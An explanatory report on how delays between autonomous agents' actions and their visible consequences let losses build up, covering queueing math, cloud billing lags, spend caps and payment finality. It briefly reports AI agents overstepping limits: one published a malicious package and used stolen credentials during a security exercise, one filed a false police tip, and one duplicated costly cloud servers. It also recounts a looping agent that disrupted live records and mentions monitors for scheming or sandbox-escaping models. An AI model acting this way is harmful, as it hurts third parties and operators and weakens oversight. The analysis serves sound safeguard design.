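# Feedback latency between the actions of autonomous agents and their observable consequences

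## What is feedback latency, and how much can happen inside it?

Feedback latency is the time from an action until the actor, or whoever oversees the actor, can observe its consequence. A cook who salts a soup can taste the result within seconds, while a shop that raises its prices may wait months to learn how customers responded. A long wait does little damage when actions are rare, because few other actions happen during it. Software that acts autonomously, quickly and all day can take thousands of further actions before the first result comes in.

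An AI agent is software of this kind. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a closed loop in which the system observes its surroundings, decides, acts, and adjusts to the results. In current agents, a language model proposes each step and the software around it, called the harness, carries the step out through tools. Tools let an agent do things such as run code, call other programs and send messages to other agents (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

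### One action on a timeline

Suppose a large online retailer lets an agent decide refund requests. On Monday at 9:00, the agent refunds a customer who has sent nothing back. It calls a payment tool, and the instruction joins a queue. The payment system sends it to the bank at 9:30, and the money reaches the customer that afternoon. The bank confirms every refund 24 hours after the agent's instruction, so the mistake enters the retailer's ledger on Tuesday at 9:00. A bookkeeper notices it at 10:40, finds no matching return, and switches off the refund tool at 11:00.

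The feedback latency is the 24 hours from the instruction to the ledger entry. Nobody at the retailer could have seen the consequence before the entry appeared on Tuesday at 9:00. The *response time* runs from then until further actions of the same kind stop. Here it was two hours, and the entry was unread for most of that time. The *exposure window* is the sum of the two, the 26 hours in which the agent kept issuing refunds under the same faulty rule.

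Discovering the refund doesn't guarantee that the retailer can get the money back. Anyone could have cancelled the instruction at no cost until 9:30 on Monday, which was the *commit point*, after which the action takes effect and simple cancellation no longer works. The *reversal window* is the period in which the retailer can still undo the refund at acceptable cost. If its terms let it reclaim a mistaken payment for seven days, the bookkeeper's discovery on Tuesday comes in time, but if they allow only twelve hours, the loss is already final by then.

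If a retailer deliberately keeps a refund in the queue for half an hour so that a person or program can check it first, that delay is a *hold*. A hold does not shorten feedback latency, because nothing has happened yet to observe. The check has to use the action itself (is there a matching return?) rather than its result. It also has to happen before the commit point. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a delivered message only "records consent too late".

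*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the same problem for an agent that writes code. The agent's operators plan to shut it down if they catch it scheming, that is, covertly working against them. But detection and shutdown both take time, and in that time the agent's code can pass into a product. The paper therefore calls for reviewing code before it is merged, so that unreviewed code cannot reach anything that matters. If detection still comes late, it prescribes quarantine to try to keep the reversal window open. Operators trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state and remove it until they have checked it again.

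An agent's action can be stopped before its operator learns of it, but stopping it doesn't undo the effects it has already had. In a 2026 security exercise, Anthropic's model Claude believed it was inside a simulation and published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package stayed online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. By then, fifteen real systems had run it, and Claude had used credentials taken from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic, which was running the exercise, found out only in a later review.

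### Three causes of delay

Sometimes the effect itself is delayed. A customer whom an agent treats badly in March may not cancel until September, and there is no cancellation to record before then. The delay can also be short. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes tools whose changes take time to appear, so the agent cannot tell whether its action succeeded when it has to choose its next step. Better logging does not shorten this kind of delay, but an operator can look for an earlier sign that tends to accompany the late effect, or allow fewer actions until the first results arrive.

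In other cases the effect has already happened but the record of it is late, as with cloud computing bills. On 1 August 2012, a defective order router at the US broker Knight Capital flooded the stock exchanges with unwanted orders. The tool Knight's staff used to monitor the firm's positions fell behind when volume was high and then gave inaccurate reports, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). When records are late, it helps to measure closer to the action. The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which does not depend on the positions report.

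Delay can also occur when a record of the consequence exists but nobody reads it. This delay counts as response time because the consequence was already observable. It happened at Knight too. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the router and the error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not look at them.

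The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April 2026, and the transcripts were in storage. Anthropic began to review them on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar event, and by the next day had identified all three incidents among 141,006 runs. The search took about a day, but it began up to three months after the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either. In another case, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

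People can review an agent's record and still miss its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what had gone wrong. A remedy for late noticing therefore has to improve what reviewers look for as well as how soon they look. Anthropic automated part of this review after the July incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, and alerts a human, so the actions it catches are now noticed before the commit point.

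Engineers also use "latency" for the time a model takes to answer, which is separate from these delays. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 working sessions with two coding agents and found that a stretch of model output took a median of 5.7 seconds and a tool call 0.3 seconds. In those 0.3 seconds the agent learns that a command ran or that the mail server accepted a message, but not whether the message should have been sent. A faster model makes matters worse in one respect, because the agent takes more actions during the 24 hours the bank still needs to confirm.

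### Counting the actions in flight

Actions whose consequences are not yet known are *outstanding*, and a result from the theory of queues gives their number. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, states it as

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ the average rate at which they arrive, and W the average time each one spends there. For an agent, an item arrives when the agent acts and leaves when the consequence becomes visible, so outstanding actions equal action rate times feedback latency. At 4 actions a minute and a delay of 24 hours, that makes 4 × 60 × 24 = 5,760.

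The proof starts with a plot of the number of items in the system over a period of length T. If the area under the curve is A, the average number present is L = A/T. If N items arrive, the arrival rate is λ = N/T. The area is also the total time that items spend waiting, so the average wait is W = A/N. Multiplying λ by W gives A/T, which is L. Little explains that this works because each item in the queue is also accumulating waiting time, so the same area can be used to calculate both L and W.

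Little's law requires few assumptions because its proof uses few. The arrival rate can vary through the day, items can leave in any order, and there doesn't have to be a service counter (one of Little's examples is a wine cellar). But the law is exact only for averages that have been measured over the same period. With a planned rate and a guessed delay, it gives a forecast. An average can also hide a much higher peak. If the retailer's ledger took in all refunds once a day at 9:00, the wait would range from 0 to 24 hours and average 12. There would then be 2,880 outstanding actions on average, but 5,760 just before each update.

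Little also shows that the law holds for each class of item separately, which may be its most useful form for agents. Suppose 99 in 100 of an agent's actions take ten minutes to show their results and the remaining one takes 90 days. At 4 actions a minute, about 40 quick actions are outstanding at any time. The slow ones occur only once every 25 minutes, but they accumulate to 5,184. An overseer who looks only at the typical latency of ten minutes will miss nearly all the outstanding actions.

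### What accumulates before the stop

Outstanding actions become a loss when they are faulty. A first estimate is

expected loss ≈ action rate × average harm per action × exposure window

If one in fifty of the refund agent's refunds is wrong by $15, the average harm is $0.30 per action. Over 26 hours the agent takes 6,240 actions, for an expected loss of $1,872. When the bookkeeper stops the agent on Tuesday at 11:00, only the first 480 refunds have reached the ledger. The last 120 are still in the half-hour queue, where the retailer can cancel them and save about $36. The other mistakes will keep appearing in the ledger until Wednesday, a day after the agent has stopped.

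The retailer can also use the estimate to decide which delay to shorten. An instant response would save two hours, or $144. Cutting the bank's confirmation from 24 hours to one would save $1,656. But the formula is optimistic, because it assumes that the first visible mistake is enough to raise the alarm. At this rate, a wrong refund reaches the ledger about every twelve and a half minutes. If a bookkeeper needs to see twenty before suspecting a pattern, the window grows by about four hours.

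Knight's losses came mainly from the time it took to respond. The router, a conventional program with no AI, turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, an average of roughly 89,000 executions and $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up when the market opened, but the monitoring tool was not connected to the router, which kept sending orders while technicians looked for the cause.

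An automatic response can also be slow. *Agentic RDZ* (2026) timed an AI agent that had to detect and correct radio interference. Over ten trials, the median times for detection, decision, correction and verification added up to 73.74 seconds. A pre-set protective reflex took 0.14 milliseconds to compute its decision, though a 100-millisecond sensing cycle limited how fast it could act in practice. In 74 seconds the refund agent would take about five actions, and at Knight's pace there would have been over 100,000 executions.

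All of this takes the rate as constant, and agents can break that assumption by starting other agents. Suppose the faulty refund agent copies itself to keep up with demand, so that the number of copies doubles every 6.5 hours, each working at the same 4 actions a minute. With E for the exposure window and d for the doubling time, the loss becomes

rate × harm × (d / ln 2) × (2^(E/d) − 1)

| Exposure window | Loss at a steady rate | Loss with doubling every 6.5 hours |
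|---|---|---|
| 6.5 hours | $468 | $675 |
| 13 hours | $936 | $2,026 |
| 26 hours | $1,872 | $10,128 |
| 52 hours | $3,744 | $172,171 |

The steady formula understates the loss because it applies the starting rate to the whole window. Doubling the window from 26 to 52 hours doubles the loss under that formula, but multiplies it by 17 when the number of copies is growing. More than half of the $10,128 is lost in the last 6.5 hours, so ending the window an hour earlier prevents far more than the average hourly loss. The overseer is also working from old information. At hour 26, when 16 copies are at work, the newest ledger entries cover hour 2, when there were on average 1.2.

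Growth of this kind also makes the agents harder to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may stay active after the agent directing them shuts down, which would keep the exposure window open after everyone believes it has closed. The controls it lists include a shutdown signal that passes down to every sub-agent, a time limit on each sub-agent's life, and a limit on how many can run at once. In the refund example, a limit of four copies would cut the 26-hour loss from $10,128 to about $5,770, because the number of copies would stop growing at hour 13 and the loss would then rise at a constant rate.

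A fault can spread without any copying by the agent. At Knight, a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new code, and the trouble began there. Trying to fix it, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old defect on those too. In other cases, the number of actions stays constant but each one does more harm than the last. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step and builds every later step on it.

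### Why agents change the sum when the delay stays the same

People set billing cycles, review meetings and dispute periods with other people in mind. With a 24-hour delay, a clerk who decides 100 refunds a day has about 100 outstanding, which a colleague can check in a morning. With the same delay, the refund agent has 5,760 outstanding. At half a minute each, a person would need 48 hours to check them, or six working days for each day the agent runs. The agent works so fast that even diligent staff will notice errors late. The SEC drew a similar lesson from Knight, that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

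The figure of four actions a minute is invented but plausible. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, agents made an average of 10.8 tool calls per request over 4.3 minutes, or about 2.5 a minute. Many of those calls only read a file or ran a test, so not all of them were actions with consequences. Over whole sessions, agents spent 92% of the time waiting for a person to read, think and type, which reduced the rate to about 12 calls an hour. Without those waits, the same agents would act about twelve times as often. That ratio is high largely because developers left some sessions open for hours or days. With every wait capped at one hour, it falls to just under three.

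Anthropic measured how long its coding agent works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. At 2.5 calls a minute, an agent would make more than 110 calls in a row in 45 minutes.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and about half the calls came from software engineering, where old versions of a file are easy to restore, so the irreversible share may be higher in other fields. At 0.8%, 5,760 outstanding actions would include about 46 irreversible ones. The rest can be reversed only within their reversal windows, and with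 a feedback latency of 24 hours, any window shorter than a day closes before the result is known.

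## What have cloud bills shown about agents that spend before the cost appears?

When an agent rents a server from a cloud provider, the customer starts owing money almost at once but may not see the charges until the next day. Only the record of the cost is delayed. Cloud bills are useful evidence about this kind of delay because the provider eventually states the loss to the cent, and its logs record when each action happened.

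### From usage to alert

Cloud usage leads to a budget alert in five steps. Each service first meters what the customer uses, such as seconds of server time or the tokens (pieces of text) that a language model reads and writes. The provider then collects the usage records from all its services and adds them up for each account. It applies prices and publishes the totals in a cost report. A budget tool compares these totals with a limit the customer has set. If the totals exceed the limit, the tool sends an alert or acts, for example by blocking new servers.

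Pricing makes the middle steps harder than they look. In *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*, a Google Cloud announcement, McMullin and Gupta (2026) explain that an AI cost is in theory quantity times price. In practice, the quantity depends on traffic, errors and storage, and the price varies between models and changes often. Discounts and credits complicate the calculation further. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers include or exclude refunds, credits, taxes and upfront fees from a budget, so the same account can have more than one spending total.

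According to its documentation, AWS updates its billing data at least once a day, and budget alerts follow the same schedule. AWS also warns that costs can pass a customer's threshold before any notification goes out. The vendor blog Private DevOps reports up to three updates a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports a lag of up to 24 hours in Cost Explorer, AWS's cost-reporting tool. For Google Cloud, Nambi (2026) writes in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that ordinary billing data can sometimes take hours to reconcile.

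Customers can pay to avoid part of this delay. The data company Snowflake lets them have their budget figures updated every hour, but its *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) warns that the hourly setting increases the computing cost of the budget itself.

Suppose a customer sets up an automatic budget action to cut off an agent once it has spent $100. The agent starts spending $272 an hour at 10:00 and passes the limit at 10:22. If the billing data next updates at 6:00 the following morning, the action stops the agent after 20 hours, when it has spent about $5,440. Lowering the limit to $10 would hardly help, because the agent would pass it at 10:02 and the action would still come at 6:00. This example assumes the action takes effect as soon as the data updates, so all of the loss comes from feedback latency.

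Private DevOps recommends alerts on forecast spending, because an alert on actual spending arrives after the money is spent. Forecast alerts work for costs that rise gradually over a month, but a forecast based on the same billing data cannot include a burst of spending that began after the last update.

### The agent that scanned a hobby network

In May 2026 this delay cost one person thousands of dollars. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how, on 9 May, an agent contacted DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the technology that runs the internet's backbone. Its user had asked it to join and index the network. The agent asked an administrator to write its registration entries because its instructions barred it from writing code in shared repositories. It gave a deadline of the following week, when the AWS key from its user would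 expire. Members pointed it to the registration guide and closed the request. That morning, one member wrote in the network's chat that an agent running on its own still needs a person to watch it.

A program typically indexes a network by scanning it, trying addresses and ports one after another to see which respond. DN42's members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could handle this. The agent instead planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. InfoQ reports that the agent rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection. It added load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, and functions on Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs.

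The agent built all this with CloudFormation, an AWS tool that creates a set of resources, called a stack, from one template. Then it applied the template repeatedly and duplicated the stack. Applying a template to an existing stack updates that stack, but creating a new stack from the same template adds a second full set of servers while the first keeps running. AWS's confirmation of a new stack doesn't include the total cost so far, so the agent could have read each duplicate as a success.

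The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. Lan Tian likewise records that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894, about 29% of the original. The operator could not return server time they had already used, so the refund depended on AWS's goodwill.

The key's expiry date would have been a poor safeguard, because seven days at the same average rate would have cost about $45,700. An expired key also blocks only new instructions and leaves running servers on. Shutting down an agent likewise does not end the exposure window if its servers stay on.

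The bill averaged $272 an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, if an alarm had sounded when the first large server started and the operator had shut everything down ten minutes later, the loss would have been about $45. Spending probably wasn't steady, though, because the duplicates accumulated. If the hourly rate had instead risen in a straight line from zero, the first ten minutes would have cost about 30 cents.

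The calculation depends more on the assumption that somebody responds to the alarm. At the steady rate, an operator who slept through it for eight hours would have lost about $2,200.

### Fifty thousand dollars in under an hour

Ten minutes would have been too slow in another case, which Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant documented in a report on enterprise AI risk. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises the case from press coverage. A global financial services provider used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, running up about $50,000 in charges.

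That is over four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. The table compares the two agents, assuming the accounting agent spent $50,000 in exactly one hour.

| Time until spending stops | DN42 agent | Accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $5 | $833 |
| 10 minutes | $45 | $8,333 |
| 1 hour | $272 | $50,000 |
| 24 hours | $6,531 | $1,200,000 |

The accounting agent spent money about 180 times as fast, so an alarm that nearly eliminates the loss in one case still allows a loss of over $8,000 in the other. The last figure is hypothetical, since the company caught the agent within the hour. It is what the agent could have spent before a day-old cost report revealed the fault, if nobody had noticed it another way.

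Churchill, whose company runs its own agents unattended for days, recommends checking a budget and a call-rate limit before each paid action. If the next call would cross either limit, the agent halts and a person gets a message. A limit of 200 calls would have kept this loss to about $670. The method avoids the billing delay because the software can count its calls as it makes them. It works less well for an agent like the one on DN42, which needed only a few calls to start servers billed by the hour. In that case, the limit has to apply to the number and size of the servers.

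The agent should also have stopped when the formatting tool failed. Churchill calls this failing closed, which means that an agent passes an error it cannot resolve to a person instead of trying again. This would have prevented another harm, one that does not appear on any bill. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and its loop disrupted live business transactions. A cost limit low enough to stop the loop early would have reduced that disruption, but only as a side effect. If the agent had only been able to propose corrections, it would not have changed the live records.

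### Watching events instead of costs

AWS's CloudTrail service logs the instructions an account receives, including RunInstances, which starts servers, and InvokeModel, which calls an AI model. InfoQ reports that these entries appear within minutes, while the resulting costs appear in billing data a day later. An operator who sets an alert on the entries can therefore learn of a new server long before its cost appears in the budget tool.

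The AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, whom InfoQ quotes, would add a block before this alert. An organisation can set a policy that stops an agent's account from starting expensive types of server, so the request fails. If something gets past the policy, the CloudTrail alert follows within minutes. Budgets come last, as a safety net. Schmidt argues that an agent that can only launch small servers "caps its own damage". This limits the cost of each server but not the total, because an agent that keeps reapplying a template can still start hundreds of small ones. The policy also needs to limit their number.

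Alerts on events are also limited because the log records instructions but not their prices, so the operator has to decide in advance which instructions should trigger an alarm. This is easy for large servers that the account doesn't normally use. It is harder for model calls, because a healthy application may make thousands a day, and an alarm on each would be useless. The accounting agent's calls would have stood out only by their rate.

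In July 2026, Google announced early anomaly alerts that use preliminary cost signals for each service, before it has calculated the actual costs. The system learns a project's normal daily pattern from its history, flags departures from it, and lists the three billing items that contribute most to a rise. Customers do not have to choose a threshold. Because the signals are daily, the alerts are better suited to runaway spending that lasts for days than to runaway spending that lasts an hour.

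None of these alerts helps if people ignore the figures. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon itself overspent by $1.8 million on a failed coding project that used Anthropic's Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. A one-day billing delay would account for less than 1% of that time, or about $12,000 at the average rate of overspending. If Amazon's internal records were about as current as those it gives its customers, nearly all of the delay was in people's response, and faster billing data would have saved very little.

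Stolen credentials can cause similar bills, but they call for different precautions. InfoQ also reports that a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude on Bedrock, AWS's service for calling AI models. Temporary credentials might have kept the attackers out, but they would not stop a faulty agent, which holds its credentials legitimately. Limiting which models the credentials could call would have helped in both cases. The agency's application needed only Haiku, a cheaper version of Claude, at an expected cost of under $100, but its keys gave access to every model on Bedrock.

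### Hard caps

A *hard cap* automatically stops further spending when the total reaches a limit, whereas after an alert someone still has to stop the agent. McMullin and Gupta acknowledge that older cost tools typically alerted managers without enforcing limits. Many companies therefore built their own caps, some of which worked by detaching the account's payment method. These caps were destructive and slow to adjust.

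Google opened its spend caps to a small group in April 2026 and to the public, as a preview, on 28 July. A customer sets a monthly amount for one service in one project. Google sends e-mails at 50%, 80% and 100% of that amount, and at 100% it pauses new usage of the service. The pause does not delete data or affect other services, and fixed fees the customer has already committed to continue. In the preview, the pause lasted until someone lifted it with one click.

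By November the caps were generally available, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Google had added live cost estimates and a way for software to manage the caps. The caps cover the Gemini API, which gives access to Google's models; the Agent Platform, for building agents; and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' code. The April version also covered Google Maps.

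This list leaves out ordinary virtual servers and load balancers, which were most of what the DN42 agent rented. If it had built the same thing on Google Cloud, a spend cap could have paused the functions while the servers kept incurring charges. The cap suits the accounting agent better, at least if its calls went to a model on a covered service.

Nambi writes that Google's caps for AI services take effect within minutes after spending reaches the threshold, and the customer pays for whatever the agent spends in those minutes. With a five-minute delay, the overrun would be about $23 at the DN42 agent's average rate and about $4,200 at the accounting agent's. A customer can allow for this by setting the cap lower. Someone willing to lose $10,000 to an agent that spends as fast as the accounting agent would need a cap of about $5,800.

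An overrun can also be far larger than the cap. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant, Jesse Davies, whose bill passed a $1,400 spending cap and reached about $18,400 overnight. The cause was again an attacker, who found a forgotten key in a published project and made over 60,000 requests. An attack is poor evidence of how often agents go wrong, but it does test how well a cap holds under heavy use. The accounting agent, with no attacker involved, spent more than twice as much in under an hour.

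AWS followed on 16 September with spend limits, which it was then offering only to a limited number of customers. According to the announcement quoted in Willison (2026), *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, a customer on a paid plan can set a monthly limit for a project, and AWS pauses the project for the rest of the month when usage reaches it. The limit covers the whole project, which would suit a case like DN42 better than Google's list of four services. The quoted text does not specify how long enforcement takes or who pays for an overrun.

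On 1 December AWS added dollar limits for individual users and groups to Bedrock through Bedrock Gateway. A company could give its researchers a higher limit than its accountants. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, writes that administrators "are able to issue a block" when someone reaches the limit. If a person must issue each block, the feature works like an alert, and its value depends on how quickly that person responds.

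Monthly limits are also a coarse control for agents that can spend a month's budget in minutes. If an agent uses up its budget on the second of the month, the project stays paused for four weeks unless someone intervenes. Google's caps now reset automatically each month, so a faulty agent that nobody has fixed or removed can start spending again. A $500 cap therefore limits the loss to about $500 a month, and the total depends on when someone investigates.

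### Caps by default

The DN42 operator did not restrict the agent's AWS access before handing it over, though they could have. According to the chat logs, they concluded afterwards that they needed a better agent next time. Safeguards that people have to set up themselves are unlikely to protect users who think this way.

Willison, a software developer, wants every service that charges by usage to have a hard spending cap by default. Customers could remove the cap only by ticking a prominent box to accept responsibility for further charges. He considers warning e-mails inadequate because one that arrives at midnight may go unread while the spending continues until morning. Caps are more urgent with agents, which make it so easy to start code that costs money.

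The main objection is that a cap can take a working service offline. A shop whose site suddenly becomes popular may reach its limit and turn away real customers. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. This is a guess, and the answer surely varies. If a shop takes $5,000 an hour, an eight-hour outage costs it $40,000 in sales, more than most of the runaway bills described above. A hobbyist whose project goes offline for a night loses almost nothing.

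This difference is a reason to set caps by default, because the people least likely to change a default are mostly beginners and hobbyists. An outage does them little harm, but a large bill can ruin them. A business with a busy site has staff who can remove or raise the cap. Google is similarly cautious and suggests that customers set their first caps on test and development environments.

A business can also avoid most of the conflict by running its agents separately from its customer-facing site. InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own AWS account, and Google's caps already apply to one project at a time. The business can then put a tight cap on the agent's project and none on the site. This doesn't work when the agent is itself part of the service, as when it answers customers' questions. The business then has to weigh the harm of leaving customers without answers against the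 risk of a runaway bill, and a limit on the calls in each conversation may work better than a single monthly cap.

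## Does faster settlement make automated payments safer?

The DN42 operator got money back only because AWS agreed to refund it. Some payment systems instead give the payer a right to recover money for weeks or months after a payment. The fastest systems mostly don't, so how an agent pays partly determines whether its mistake is permanent.

### From authorisation to dispute

Suppose a software company lets an agent collect a $40 subscription fee from a customer's bank account. *Authorisation* is the payer's permission, which this customer gave when signing up. In a card payment, the buyer's bank also approves the amount while the buyer waits. In *clearing*, the banks exchange payment instructions and work out what each owes the others. In *settlement*, the money moves between the banks. *Finality* is the point at which the transfer is legally complete and the sender can no longer revoke it.

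Two further stages occur only when something goes wrong. A *return* sends the payment back through the same network, for example because the customer has closed the account. A *dispute* is a challenge to the payment, and somebody then has to decide who bears the loss.

A payment can settle weeks before it becomes final. The company may receive the $40 and lose it seven weeks later, when the customer tells the bank that they never agreed to pay. In an instant payment system, a payment becomes final when it settles.

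Who starts the payment also matters. A subscription fee is usually a *debit*, in which the company pulls money from the customer's account. A debit can surprise the customer, which is one reason to give customers a long time to object. In a *credit*, the payer or the payer's agent gives the instruction to send the money.

### Four kinds of payment compared

US companies can collect debits through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that processes bank payments in batches. Benton (2025) explains in *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* that ordinary ACH transfers take one to three business days, and that the network closes at weekends and on federal holidays. The two US instant payment systems, RTP and FedNow, run at all hours and handle only credits.

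The newest of the four is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for something on the web when requesting it. The software pays in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that first developed x402, reports that payments settle in about a second. The table's range for card disputes, 60 to 180 days, comes from Eco, a stablecoin company.

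| Payment | Time to settle | When a problem can surface | When the payer can recover the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH debit | One to three business days, or the same day for a higher fee | Within two banking days for most returns; up to 60 calendar days for unauthorised consumer debits | The same periods, then a slower claim between banks for one or two years |
| Card | Approval in seconds, settlement usually some days later | Whenever the buyer notices, for example when goods don't arrive | Typically 60 to 180 days |
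| Instant bank transfer | Seconds | A failed transfer at once; a wrong payee or a bad purchase at any later time | No right of recall, though the recipient's bank may agree to return the money |
| Stablecoin under x402 | About a second | A failed transfer almost at once; a bad purchase at any later time | Only if the seller sends a refund |

ACH debits and card payments usually take days to settle, but both give the payer a period in which to reclaim money. The two kinds of payment that settle in seconds give the payer no right to reverse them. *The Evolution of Bank Payments* (2024) says that RTP payments are irrevocable, but that banks have a process for asking each other to return money a customer sent in error. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* warns customers that they are not guaranteed to get their money back if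 they mistype an account number.

US consumers have one more protection, even after a transfer is final between banks. Benton writes that if a consumer reports an unauthorised FedNow transfer in time, the consumer's bank must follow federal refund rules even when it has no right to recover the money through FedNow. The bank may then bear the loss instead of the customer. These rules cover accounts held mainly for personal or household use, so a business whose agent pays the wrong supplier cannot rely on them.

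It is less clear what happens when a consumer's own agent makes the mistake. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) write in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* that it is hard under current rules to separate unauthorised use from the user's own negligence when an agent invents a detail and misdirects the money.

### Twelve thousand debits still open

Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, gives two deadlines for returning an unauthorised debit in *Limitation on Warranty Claims*. For a business account, the return must reach the collecting company's bank by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement, which is also the standard deadline for most other returns. For a consumer account, the deadline is the opening of the banking day after the 60th calendar day following settlement.

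An agent that makes 200 consumer debits a day therefore has 200 × 60 = 12,000 still open to return. At $40 each, customers could take back $480,000. Most of the debits are presumably sound, but the company cannot yet tell which. If one in a hundred charges a customer who had cancelled, 120 of the open debits are wrong. A customer who reads only a monthly statement may take 30 days to notice the first wrong debit, and by then the agent has made another 6,000 debits. With business accounts, only about 400 debits would be open, or somewhat more over a weekend.

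Returning the debit adds another delay after the customer complains. Since October 2024, a bank must return the debit by the opening of the sixth banking day after it finishes reviewing the customer's signed statement, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*. Six banking days usually span eight calendar days, enough time for 1,600 more debits. The rule was partly meant to warn the collecting company sooner so that it could prevent further unauthorised debits.

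After the return deadline, the customer's bank can still make a claim against the collecting company's bank, which guaranteed that the customer had authorised the debit. Such a claim is much weaker than a return, because the collecting company's bank can contest it and may never pay. The customer's bank has one year to make the claim for a business account and two years for a consumer account, and in two years the agent would make 146,000 debits.

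The long window protects the customer from the agent, and the company that runs the agent bears the cost. If the agent sends money out by ACH instead, the company has much less protection. Its bank can ask, for any reason, that the recipient's bank return a payment. The recipient's bank must reply within ten banking days but may refuse.

ACH returns also cover only some kinds of mistake. Nacha excludes disputes about late delivery or the quality of goods, which the buyer and seller have to resolve between themselves. If an agent pays the right company for the wrong printer, the payment was authorised, so it can't be returned through the network, however slowly it settles.

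### Nine and a half hours

In May 2026, Nacha's *Request for Comment/Request for Information* (2026) proposed requiring banks to submit some of these returns by 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on the first banking day after settlement, 9.5 hours earlier than the current deadline. The change would apply to eight return reasons that a computer can establish without human judgement, such as a closed account, an invalid account number, a stop-payment order or a duplicate. These reasons account for about 35% of returns.

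The hours saved are between late afternoon and about 2:15 in the morning. Staff who have gone home gain little from that, but an agent that works through the night could stop sooner. If it made 200 debits a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, it would make about 79 fewer before the news arrived. Earlier news would probably help most with duplicates, because an agent caught in a loop may submit the same debit repeatedly. The company would still have to receive the reports and act on them, and Nacha notes that banks may need to send them more often.

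The proposal would not change the 60-day deadline for unauthorised consumer debits, so the 12,000 would stay open. The rules cause only part of the present delay. Banks are already allowed to send returns on the same day, and 60.4% of the banks that responded to a 2024 survey did so for at least some returns. About a third of that group did so for less than a quarter of their returns. Some banks avoided same-day returns because they mistakenly believed there was a fee.

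Comments on the proposal closed on 26 June 2026, and the proposed start date is 15 September 2028. The long lead time is meant to allow for software changes and training.

### What an instant payment confirms

An x402 payment begins when an agent requests something, such as a data file, from a server. The server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request, and a service called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment. Then the server sends the file. Under the protocol's *exact* scheme the agent authorises a fixed price, and under *upto* it authorises a maximum. Both kinds of payment are irreversible once they settle.

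With instant settlement, an agent buying data can confirm within about a second that the seller has the money. That confirmation doesn't show whether the data is accurate, whether the agent needed it, or whether another seller charged half as much. Instant settlement therefore cuts the feedback latency of the payment almost to zero but doesn't change how long it takes to discover a bad purchase.

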